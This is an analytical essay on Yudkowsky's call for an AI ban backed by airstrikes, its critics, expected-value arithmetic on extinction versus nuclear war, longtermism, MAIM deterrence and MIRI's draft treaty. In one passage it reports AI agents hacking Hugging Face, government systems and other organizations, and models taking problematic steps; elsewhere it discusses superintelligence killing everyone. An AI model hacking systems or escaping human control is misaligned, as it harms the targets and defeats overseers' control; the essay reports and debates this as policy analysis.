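Yudkowsky says plainly in the essay that AI will kill everyone, and he considers that outcome worse than a full nuclear exchange. His critics represented him fairly on both points.

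The essay is compatible both with a belief in rights and with the view that only the total good and harm matter. A reader could infer that Yudkowsky holds the second view, because his proposal overrides the sovereignty of a country that never joined the agreement and the essay doesn't mention the people inside the data center. But the essay states no general principle that a greater good cancels every right and law. People who believe in rights often allow exceptions to prevent a great enough disaster, and the death of everybody is the greatest disaster anyone could cite.

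The essay treats an airstrike as a way to protect a worldwide ban that already exists, and argues that stopping one lab or one country would not help because others would carry on. This implies that a private attack on a single company would be useless, a conclusion Yudkowsky draws himself in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He writes that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of humanity, but would only slightly delay everyone's death. He compares such violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not work however certain the parent was of the diagnosis.

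He also points out that people who feared nuclear war in 1945 worked to create an international system against the spread of nuclear weapons rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines. He cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones, and argues that terrorists lose the sympathy of the public and politicians whose help a ban would need.

These are good reasons to expect that an attack on an AI company would do more harm than good. They are less decisive against someone who wants only to delay AI until governments can agree on a treaty. Yudkowsky has to answer that violence would make the treaty less likely. That is probably true, but it is a prediction about politics, and a desperate person might reject it. An outright moral prohibition on private violence would be safer because it would not depend on that prediction.

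Yudkowsky says almost nothing in the essay about gentler means, although he later made clear that diplomacy would come first. He never suggests that anyone who accepts his argument may act on it. All his proposals are for governments to carry out, and the day after publication he distinguished lawful force from violence by individuals.

Torres and Andreessen are therefore right that the essay endorses preventive force, if they mean force by states. To extend this to violence by individuals, a reader would have to assume that private attacks would work, which Yudkowsky denies, and that they are permitted, which he never says. Concern about extinction also doesn't necessarily lead to support for airstrikes by states. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum shared that concern but opposed the strikes because he expected them to fail.

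But Torres's warning was partly about psychology, and a frightened person may not check whether an argument is complete. Tech Policy Press reported that in April 2026, a man who had said AI would probably end the human race threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The attack supports Torres's fear of "lone wolves" better than it supports Torres's account of what drives them, because the man had talked about extinction, not a lost utopia.

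### Brennan's reply

The writer Ozy Brennan answered Torres in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan agrees that the acronym refers to something real. Yudkowsky and Andreessen reach opposite conclusions about AI, but both assume that the human mind is not unique and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread among the stars. Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in colonizing space.

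Brennan thinks that Torres mistakes thought experiments for plans. Moral philosophers of every school discuss repugnant cases, such as whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire, because extreme cases reveal where a principle fails. Philosophers who study Pascal's mugging mostly regard it as a paradox and try to resolve it. Brennan also says that people reorganize their lives around AI because they expect it within decades, not because of a one-in-a-billion chance. This is a good answer to the comparison with the German lunatic, at least in Yudkowsky's case.

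But Brennan also concedes that the danger in effective altruism and rationalism comes from their members' unusual willingness to act on some of their ethical theories. By contrast, studies by the philosophers Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel found that professional ethicists mostly ignore their own theories in daily life. Members of these communities talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion. Brennan gives a sound reason for getting off before genocide. Human reasoning is fallible, so a person who concludes that a genocide is justified is much more likely to have made a mistake than to have discovered a rare exception. But people who get off the train find it hard to name a principle for deciding where to stop. Torres could reasonably reply that a movement with no agreed stopping point should worry people outside it.

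Brennan argues that Yudkowsky's willingness to accept nuclear risk is no different from that of governments since 1945. NATO members helped Ukraine even though doing so may have raised the risk that Russia would use a nuclear weapon. Nobody would want fear of nuclear war to stop them from dealing with a country about to release a virus a thousand times worse than COVID-19. These examples show that accepting some nuclear risk is normal, but Brennan exaggerates the similarity. Supplying weapons to a country under invasion is much less provocative than bombing a nuclear power's territory to stop a project that has harmed nobody. American and Soviet leaders considered preventive attacks of that kind during the Cold War but did not carry them out.

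Brennan also responds to the threats Torres received, which included a warning that an "EA superhero" would break Torres's kneecaps. Brennan condemns the threats, but notes that people on the internet send death threats over films. If one person in ten thousand is willing to send them, any critic of a large movement will get some, and the other 9,999 members are not to blame.

Brennan's sharpest point was that Torres supported a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Brennan could not see how anybody would enforce it without some threat of military force. Yudkowsky had at least said that his plan might require force. Torres might answer that a moratorium could rest on domestic law and economic pressure, and that a country's refusal to join would not justify a war. That position is coherent, but anyone who holds it has to accept that the moratorium might fail. Yudkowsky rejects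 that position because he thinks a single failure would kill everyone.

### Torres calls for a shutdown

The question about enforcement became more pressing as Torres's demands hardened. In *AI Almost Started World War III with China*, published on 3 October, Torres (2026) wrote that it was "past time to shut them all down, now", wording very close to the headline of Yudkowsky's essay.

Torres's reasons were mostly recent events. In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Australian government systems, and models made by Anthropic and Google had each hacked three organizations. Torres complained that nobody had been held accountable. Torres also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside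 evaluators would consider problematic. Torres's other reasons were the false report about the Chinese ship, the use of AI for mass surveillance and for choosing targets in Iran, and the creation of viruses not found in nature.

Torres had also come to argue that AI could cause human extinction, though not only through the failure to control a superintelligence that Yudkowsky fears. Torres thinks that even if developers built a "safe" one, people would most likely lose power and eventually die out, because the companies' leaders would be content to see digital beings take over. Torres (2025), in *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally*, had already attributed this outlook to many of the industry's most powerful figures. Solving alignment would therefore not satisfy Torres, though it would in principle remove Yudkowsky's objection.

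## Whether the argument is longtermist

Torres read the TIME essay as a defense of a future among the stars. One way to test whether the argument needs such a future is to give moral weight only to the eight billion people alive today and see whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, a reader who rejects longtermism still has to answer the argument. The test doesn't show whether the author is a longtermist, since a longtermist can also give reasons that have nothing to do with the far future.

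The philosopher William MacAskill, who did much to popularize longtermism, defined a weak and a strong version of it in a comment on Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). The weak version holds that the far future is a key moral priority, while the strong version holds that protecting future generations should be the key priority. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2021 paper by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, had defined the strong version more exactly. It argues that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

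According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the best-known argument for this view has three premises: an enormous number of people may live in the future, their lives will probably be good, and a world with more good lives is better, other things being equal. An argument that counts only people now alive does not use the third premise.

### Who dies in the essay

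Yudkowsky's TIME essay is about people alive today. He wants China to understand that the technology would kill everyone there as well as in the United States. He gives the most space to Nina, the child who lost a tooth, and says that his policy would create a chance that "maybe Nina will live". He warns policymakers that their own kids will die if they carry on as usual. He never mentions future generations, the settlement of space or the number of people who might one day exist, and the word "longtermism" appears neither in the essay nor in his notes of 30 and 31 March. The second note ends with the hope that many people might wake up one day and decide "that they didn't want to die", which they could do without holding any moral theory.

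Yudkowsky makes two points that concern more than living people, though neither involves the far future. He expects all biological life on Earth to die along with humanity, and he raises the possibility of conscious AIs in an aside.

Yudkowsky also doesn't think extinction is distant. When Andrew Ng complained that hypothetical harms from AI were getting too much attention compared with real ones, Yudkowsky replied that the extermination of humanity was a "mid-term harm". His example of a near-term harm was large numbers of young people giving up on dating. He didn't explain there why he thinks extinction would be so bad. A longtermist could also expect it within decades and care mainly about the billions of years that would be lost.

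### Signs of longtermism elsewhere

Yudkowsky's other writing offers more support for Torres's view. In 1998 he put the Singularity ahead of humanity, and in his 2023 reply about how many people may die he hoped that the survivors might still reach the stars. Reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, the New Statesman (2025) critic found longtermist thought in Yudkowsky's early work, where a godlike AI offered a way past the limits of ordinary utilitarian reform. The critic also thought that Yudkowsky valued life mostly as a way of keeping score. That is hard to reconcile with the passage about Nina, though a skeptic could call it rhetoric.

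Better evidence comes from what Yudkowsky wants after the ban. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* argues that he and Soares would regard never building a superintelligence as an existential catastrophe in itself, because people probably cannot reach utopia without one. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) also concludes that they seem to favor building one eventually. Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty has no end date, but that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses to help the world through the transition. Yudkowsky left room for this in the TIME essay, so his position has been fairly consistent.

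Torres groups longtermism with the other TESCREAL movements because they share the hope of a posthuman utopia. Torres once called the whole outlook "longtermism", but explained in Truthdig that the acronym better captures the overlapping ideas that shaped it. According to Torres, people with this outlook consider anything that would permanently prevent the posthuman future they want an existential risk. On this view, reducing existential risk is the same as making utopia more likely, so Torres can read the proposed airstrike as a defense of utopia even though the op-ed doesn't mention utopia.

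Grouping Yudkowsky with longtermists helps explain why he and his circle were thinking about superintelligence decades before most people, but the essay's argument doesn't require longtermism. A parent may hope that their child's descendants will settle other planets, but they would want the child to survive even without that hope.

### The sum for people alive today

Suppose Yudkowsky's policy (a worldwide ban backed by the threat of airstrikes) cuts the probability of extinction by *d* but adds a probability *q* of a nuclear war that kills five billion of the world's eight billion people. In expectation, the policy saves 8*d* billion lives and loses 5*q* billion, so it saves more than it loses only if *q* is less than 1.6*d*.

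If the policy cuts the risk of extinction by 90 percentage points, it passes even when war is certain, because it prevents 7.2 billion expected deaths out of eight billion people, more than the five billion deaths assumed for the war. The same is true of any cut above 62.5 points. With a cut of 20 points, the policy passes only if it raises the chance of war by less than 32 points. With a cut of five points, the limit is 8 points.

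The five billion figure comes from research on nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin most harvests. Shulman and Thornley cite the researcher Luisa Rodriguez's estimate that the famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people in expectation. Some scientists doubt that the climate would react so severely. Shulman expects fewer warheads, a lower chance of nuclear winter and better emergency measures, but he and Thornley still put the expected deaths in the billions. If the true figure is two billion, the limit on *q* rises to 4*d*, so a five-point cut would justify up to a 20 percent risk of war.

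The calculation is nearly the same for someone who cares about only one child. If a nuclear war kills five people in eight at random, the policy improves Nina's chance of surviving when *q* is below about 1.6*d*. Yudkowsky believes that she will almost certainly die without the ban. If he also believes that the ban would probably work, he can justify a considerable risk of war without longtermism.

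The sum also supports Yudkowsky's ranking of extinction above a full nuclear exchange. If he counts only deaths among living people, extinction is just 1.6 times as bad as the war.

### Adding the far future

Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives changes the result completely when *d* is small. By the method used in Häggström's German example, cutting the risk by one in a million is worth ten billion lives, twice the number who would die if nuclear war were certain.

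*More Longtermism* (Ball 2022) quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias's example of where such reasoning can lead. Suppose that climate change has a 0.001 percent chance of causing human extinction, and that killing half of all people would lower the chance to 0.0001 percent. Yglesias wrote that a certain kind of longtermist would approve. The killing would save about 72,000 living people in expectation and kill four billion, but if 10^16 future lives are at stake, it would also save an expected ninety billion of them.

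But a nuclear war might also ruin the long future. Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5 percent, and the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at about 0.1 percent. Together these imply that roughly one such war in fifty would do permanent damage. If such a war were certain, the expected loss would be 2 percent of 10^16 future lives, or 200 trillion, far more than the one-in-a-million cut would save. On these figures a longtermist should accept the policy only if *q* is below about 50*d*.

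| Cut in the risk of extinction | Highest acceptable risk of war, counting people alive now | Highest acceptable risk of war, counting 10^16 future lives as well |
|---|---|---|
| 90 points | any | any |
| 20 points | 32% | any |
| 5 points | 8% | any |
| 1 point | 1.6% | 50% |
| 0.1 points | 0.16% | 5% |
| one in a million | 0.00016% | 0.005% |

In the top row, a high P(doom) and confidence in the ban are enough to justify the policy without longtermism. Longtermism matters when the policy would reduce the risk only slightly. If the policy cut the risk by one percentage point and added a 10 percent chance of war, someone who counted only people alive today should reject it, but a longtermist who accepted these figures should support it. Yudkowsky's critics are right that longtermist arithmetic can justify far more dangerous threats than ordinary arithmetic can, but he doesn't rely on the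 cases where the two give different answers.

Someone could take a position in between, ignoring the 10^16 but still thinking it especially bad for one generation to end everything that earlier ones built. That person would accept more risk of war than the middle column allows.

Longtermists also disagree about whether extinction caused by AI would be so great a loss. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* points out that if AI systems replaced humanity, they might go on to fill the universe. The deaths of eight billion people would still be an absolute disaster, but they would not necessarily leave the cosmos empty. Yudkowsky would reply that an AI that cares nothing for sentient life is unlikely to create a future worth having. Even so, a longtermist has to judge what the AI systems would do afterward, which matters much less to somebody who simply doesn't want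 to be killed.

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) observed that longtermists in effective altruism seemed more concerned than before with AI risks other than extinction. She suggested this was because alignment looked more promising and people were worried about how the United States was governed, though she thought social reasons might also explain the shift.

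### Ninety-nine percent or twenty

The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum who called the bombing of Chinese data centers suicidal also wrote that someone who put the chance of doom above 99 percent could reasonably accept a massive increase in the risk of nuclear war. For anyone below 20 percent, the critic wrote, the plan was "absolutely insane". Rob Bensinger of MIRI disagreed, replying that even a 15 percent risk of extinction should make people far more afraid of AGI than of nuclear war. The critic then asked how likely a large nuclear war would be if the United States bombed a Chinese data center, and how much of the risk from AI the strategy would remove.

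Those are the right questions because they concern *q* and *d*, whereas the critic's original rule used only P(doom). P(doom) sets an upper limit on *d*, since a policy cannot remove more risk than there is, but *d* may be much smaller. For someone who puts the chance of doom at 99 percent but gives the ban a one in twenty chance of working, *d* is about five points, and the policy is worth at most an 8 percent risk of war. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 20 percent but is confident that the ban would work can accept a risk of nearly 32 percent, so the person who thinks doom is less likely should be more willing to risk a war.

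So the critic's rule is wrong in general, although the critic may be right about China. An airstrike there could easily carry a higher risk of nuclear war than a 15 or 20 percent chance of doom would justify. Repeated strikes would also increase the risk, since if each strike on a nuclear power had a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, ten would have about a 40 percent chance.

### Preventing catastrophe for the sake of the living

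In a 2022 post, a year before the TIME essay, Alexander argued that people who worry about AI should stop opening with the far future. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. On that timeline, an unaligned AI might kill a reader under fifty and everyone the reader knew. Alexander thought this warning would get people's attention far better than asking them to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. He also thought the two approaches rarely led to different decisions in practice.

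Alexander gave one example where longtermists and people who ignore future generations would choose differently. Suppose a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or fund a project with a 1 percent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who ignores future generations, but a longtermist would much prefer to prevent the war. Alexander admitted that he had to invent an unrealistically good way of ending poverty to make the two options equal. One commenter replied that his approach works only if the danger is large. If the risk were one in a thousand over thirty years, the commenter argued, AI might still be a longtermist's top priority, but it would no longer be an obvious priority for people who care mainly about the near future.

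Shulman and Thornley calculated how much government spending on preventing catastrophes could be justified by concern for living people. They considered measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assumed that together these measures would reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Government agencies put a money value on preventing a death, based on what people pay or accept for small changes in their own risk. At $7 million a life, the low end of one agency's range, and with the highest official discount rate, the benefit comes to $646 billion. Americans already alive would gain about 80 percent of the years of life saved, and their share of the benefit, about $517 billion,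 exceeds the cost of the measures.

Shulman and Thornley object that the longtermist argument "overshoots". A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut medical care and pensions, build permanent underground colonies, or hold back useful technology. Voters would not accept this, so a democracy cannot base its policy on the argument.

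This is a good reason to avoid longtermism when the risk is tiny, but a weaker objection to Yudkowsky, who thinks the risk is enormous. Still, their calculation doesn't support his policy. For AI they recommend research on alignment, governance, and what happens inside neural networks, none of which could start a war. They show that a government can justify a great deal of prevention without appealing to the far future, but whether it can justify an airstrike depends on *d* and *q*.

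### What living people would lose

In a comment on Alexander's post, MacAskill worried that the advice could backfire. He predicted that people who thought about AI without longtermism would notice how much a well-behaved superintelligence could do for them, perhaps including blissful digital immortality. They would become accelerationists if they thought the danger was small by comparison.

Four years later, Bostrom made much the same case for speed in a formal model that counted only years of life among people who already exist. He compared building a superintelligence to having risky heart surgery, because without it about 170,000 people die every day and everyone alive now will eventually die too. He assumed that people have 40 years left on average, and that a friendly superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years.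 If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97 percent.

A reader on LessWrong raised a cruder version of this objection in 2023, calling a long ban mass manslaughter. Bostrom's version is harder to dismiss because it allows for a very high chance that the AI kills everyone. Yudkowsky once estimated that chance at 99.5 percent, which would leave people seven expected years of life if somebody launched a superintelligence. By that estimate, he should still prefer never to build one. At 95 percent, people would have 70 expected years, and launching would be better under Bostrom's model.

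The result depends heavily on how people value a very long life. Few people would give up 40 years of life for a 3 percent chance of 1,400. Bostrom's more complicated models allow for each additional year being worth less than the one before, and for people caring less about years far in the future. If people discount later years by 3 percent a year, one of the rates he uses, the threshold for launching now instead of never falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

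Yudkowsky is also asking for a delay, though a very long one. If a ban lasted 30 years and ended with a perfectly safe superintelligence, then at Bostrom's constant death rate a little under half of the people alive today would survive to benefit, and the average person could expect about 680 years of life. An immediate launch would do better only if its chance of killing everyone were below about 51 percent. Bostrom usually finds that the best delay is a few years at most, because he assumes that safety research makes steady progress and that people die during each year of waiting. For the sake of people alive today, Yudkowsky's demand for decades is therefore harder to defend than using force to secure a delay of a few years would be.

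Longtermists can accept longer delays. Bostrom noted that his earlier work had shown that, if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. A thirty-year wait deprives many people now alive of their chance at a longer life, but it hardly matters against millions of years. Anyone with a moderate P(doom) who supports such a long ban may be relying on longtermism, whether or not they mention it. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, Bostrom explained that he had meant to analyze the longtermist view too but had left it out because the paper was already long. He added that his conclusions did not settle which timing would be best overall.

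The paper didn't persuade Häggström, whose worries about Bostrom's earlier arithmetic had first alarmed Torres. In *full speed ahead*, he called accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was 58 and described the race to superintelligence as a threat to his own chance of reaching 65, an objection that doesn't depend on concern for the far future.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

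The sum takes *d* as given, although much of the disagreement is about whether strikes would work. If they only led AI projects to continue in secret, as Iraq's nuclear program did after the raid on Osirak, *d* could be very small. The sum also counts the ban and the airstrikes together. Suppose a ban enforced through chip controls and sanctions would cut the risk of extinction by 50 percentage points, and adding airstrikes would cut it by another five. Those five points alone would have to justify the entire added risk of war, so the limit would be 8 percent. Yudkowsky would say that a ban without force is worth almost nothing, and his case depends on that claim as much as on his P(doom).

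The sum also counts every death equally, whoever causes it. Many people believe that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, and that nobody may do certain things to innocent people even to prevent more deaths, a limit philosophers call a side-constraint. An alliance that bombed a data center would kill some of its staff, and if a nuclear war followed, most of the victims would be people who had never agreed to the risk. Even people who would set these limits aside to prevent extinction would usually want much better evidence than a favorable expected value, particularly one based on one man's estimate of a danger that has never occurred.

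Other experts' estimates were far lower than Yudkowsky's. In a 2022 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Ord's estimate of existential risk from AI was 10 percent over a century. These figures are old, and an earlier survey had found that researchers' answers shifted implausibly with small changes in wording. They still raise the question of how much weight someone who trusts Yudkowsky should give to people who disagree with him. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* tried to answer that question, but its author later wrote that a second version should either drop the overall claim or defend it more explicitly.

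If a reader averages Yudkowsky's estimate of 99 percent with the surveyed researchers' 5 percent, the risk is 52 percent. Living people could then accept up to an 83 percent chance of nuclear war, provided the ban would remove the whole risk. If the reader gives Yudkowsky's estimate only one-tenth of the weight, the risk falls to about 14 percent and the limit to 23 percent. One participant in the forum debate argued that even after such an adjustment, people who know their view is unusual among experts should be cautious about taking extreme action, because otherwise the most alarmed person in any field would act while everyone else thought it a mistake. He was less worried about this in Yudkowsky's case, because Yudkowsky was recommending a policy to governments, which would also hear from the other experts.

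## From op-ed to draft treaty and deterrence doctrine, 2025 to 2026

Yudkowsky wanted governments to ban large training runs and to defend the ban by force. Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argued that governments would sabotage each other's AI projects even if nobody signed a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies companies with training data.

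They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could destroy it in response. The comparison is loose because nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would act first to stop a rival's AI project from succeeding.

### Deterrence by sabotage

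Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the argument for critics. A country that alone had a superintelligence could invent weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even be able to neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals couldn't safely rely on a promise not to do so, and they would also worry that the developers might lose control of the system. The danger would be greatest during an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do all the research to build their successors and a small lead might quickly become a decisive one. A government that saw this coming would try to prevent it.

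Hendrycks and Khoja think it could, because the largest data centers are too big and too hot to put underground easily, most labs have poor security, and powerful states could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The possible attacks form an escalation ladder. David Abecassis of MIRI summarizes it in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025):

1. Covert sabotage of a rival's AI project.
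2. Open cyberattacks.
3. Physical attacks, such as missile strikes on data centers.
4. Broader hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI.

A state that starts at the bottom gives its rival a chance to back down, and may find that a mild attack is enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks. They expect states to threaten each other anyway and want to make the threats predictable enough to prevent a war. But a threat works only if the other side believes it, so a government that took their advice would have to be ready to carry out its threats.

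Abecassis begins his response by quoting the op-ed's line about a rogue data center. Yudkowsky's plan and MAIM both assume that other states can see dangerous AI progress coming and stop it by force. They differ most in the likely target. Yudkowsky hoped the United States and China would act together against a smaller holdout, while MAIM is mainly a threat between those two countries. MAIM also lets AI development continue, as long as neither side tries to get far ahead of the other. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because rivals who distrust each other wouldn't keep to one without a way to detect and stop cheating, a point on which Yudkowsky would agree.

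### When to attack, and whether it would work

A state that wants to deter its rivals needs a red line, a point at which they can expect it to act. Hendrycks gives the example of the intelligence recursion. Abecassis thinks this is far too late, because automated researchers might produce something decisive before anyone abroad noticed and responded. He also expects developers to approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. A model that becomes better at programming probably becomes better at AI research too, and even its developers can't predict by how much. Foreign governments would have to rely on spies to judge these advances. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raised the same difficulty.

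Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, and that a red line can be vague. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. The example is less reassuring for AI, because everybody would notice if the grid failed, while a recursion could begin inside a data center that looked unchanged from outside.

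Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest starting with espionage and ambiguous warnings and moving toward formal verification later. That could work while labs remain easy to spy on.

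Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would achieve much. Developers who discover tampering in a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, probably damaged only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's projects, and AI development slowed but did not stop. These games are weak evidence about a real war, but they fit what happened to Iraq's nuclear program after Osirak.

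Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the American military, questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) pointed out that a country that gives up its AI program loses about as much as one whose program is destroyed, so it might as well keep going and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because a country that kept racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, which would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable case for slowing a rival down, but it would not satisfy Yudkowsky, who thinks a superintelligence that arrived a few years later would kill just as many people.

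The RAND researchers also called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country trying to dominate everyone else is the aggressor and that its rivals would be defending themselves. That argument may be politically persuasive, but the strikes would face the same legal obstacles as any other preventive strike. Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND researchers, later warned in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", ready to start a war on unclear evidence.

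Hendrycks and Khoja say complaints like this are really about the race to superintelligence, which would frighten governments with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since poor intelligence about a rival is dangerous under any policy. But a government that has announced it will attack under certain conditions will find it harder to wait for better evidence when those conditions seem to be met.

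In September 2025, they compared MAIM to America's continuing efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. The missing uranium and the renewed war of 2026 have since made the comparison look worse.

MAIM also works best if data centers are easy to attack. If developers protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, states could threaten them only with missiles, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as a dangerously unstable situation. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want countries to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could take as a serious escalation. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney says supporters of MAIM might build data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and deliberately stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. The weaker security would also help criminals steal a model.

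Delaney also tried to estimate whether MAIM would happen at all. He took the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and broke the prediction into three steps:

- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 percent).
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

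Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. This is not the probability of an airstrike, because hacking and covert sabotage, which he considers much more likely, could cause the entire delay. His list of more extreme options includes killing leading AI researchers and detonating a nuclear weapon high above the United States to destroy its electronics. Wildeford was also skeptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Delaney doubted that either country could get far enough ahead to dominate the other, because they were only months apart.

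Abecassis concluded that deterrence would need a much earlier red line, drawn at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Inspectors can count chips, but nobody can reliably measure how close a model is to automating research. He and his colleagues based their own proposal on that idea.

### The book's chip limit and its reviewers

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They wanted an international authority to monitor every cluster of more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024, according to Transformer's *Book Review*. Eight such chips fit in one server and cost roughly $250,000. Yudkowsky and Soares also wanted to outlaw publishing research on more efficient and powerful AI techniques, which the op-ed had not demanded.

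Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* quotes the passage on enforcement. Yudkowsky and Soares want allied governments to disable an illegal data center with "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes". They would accept some risk of nuclear war to do so, arguing that "data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons". This is the op-ed's policy with two improvements. The word "conventional" rules out the misreading that caused so much trouble in 2023, and the governments now have options other than bombing.

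Reason's reviewer listed these measures in a hostile summary of the book. Transformer's reviewer took the danger seriously and thought shutting everything down might be sensible, but complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had described their policies "in the most shocking way possible". The reviewer thought they should have explained that every international agreement implicitly depends on the threat of military force. That is an overstatement, because the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, relied on trade restrictions and financial help. It would be fairer to say that states have sometimes used force to stop the spread of weapons, and that Yudkowsky and Soares want them to treat AI the same way.

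Other reviewers showed less interest in the strikes. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, focused on whether alignment is as hard as the book claims. He gave the proposed treaty one sentence and didn't mention force. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) complained of "bad geopolitical assessment" in its subheading. Most of these writers debated whether superintelligence would kill everyone, and treated the airstrikes as at most a sign of how strongly Yudkowsky and Soares believed it would.

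### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's Technical Governance Team turned the demand for a ban into legal text. One version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the book's website. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which keeps most of the provisions but puts different people in charge.

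Both versions sort training runs by size. Anyone may do a run below 10^22 FLOP without asking. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers must report the run in advance, hand over their code, let officials examine the data and accept monitoring. Above 10^24, training is illegal unless the governing body approves an exception, for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. A lower limit of 10^23 applies to further training of existing models. The weights of many existing models are already public, so governments can't stop people from running these models but might keep them from improving the models much.

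The ban would cover models that were ordinary by 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much computation is dangerous. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high could be fatal, while setting it too low would only mean losing money and useful technology.

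To stop people from training in secret, the draft also requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. At full speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Anyone trying to break the ban in a reasonable time would need a bigger cluster, which inspectors would be looking for.

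Any such limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep up, governments would have to cut the 16-chip limit by two-thirds every year. After four years it would be a fifth of one H100, roughly the power of a home computer. Governments would then be policing ordinary computers, as Haldar predicted would happen under a ban.

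The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient AI chips, on spreading training across many sites, and on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis remain legal. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in their organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep the limits from becoming useless.

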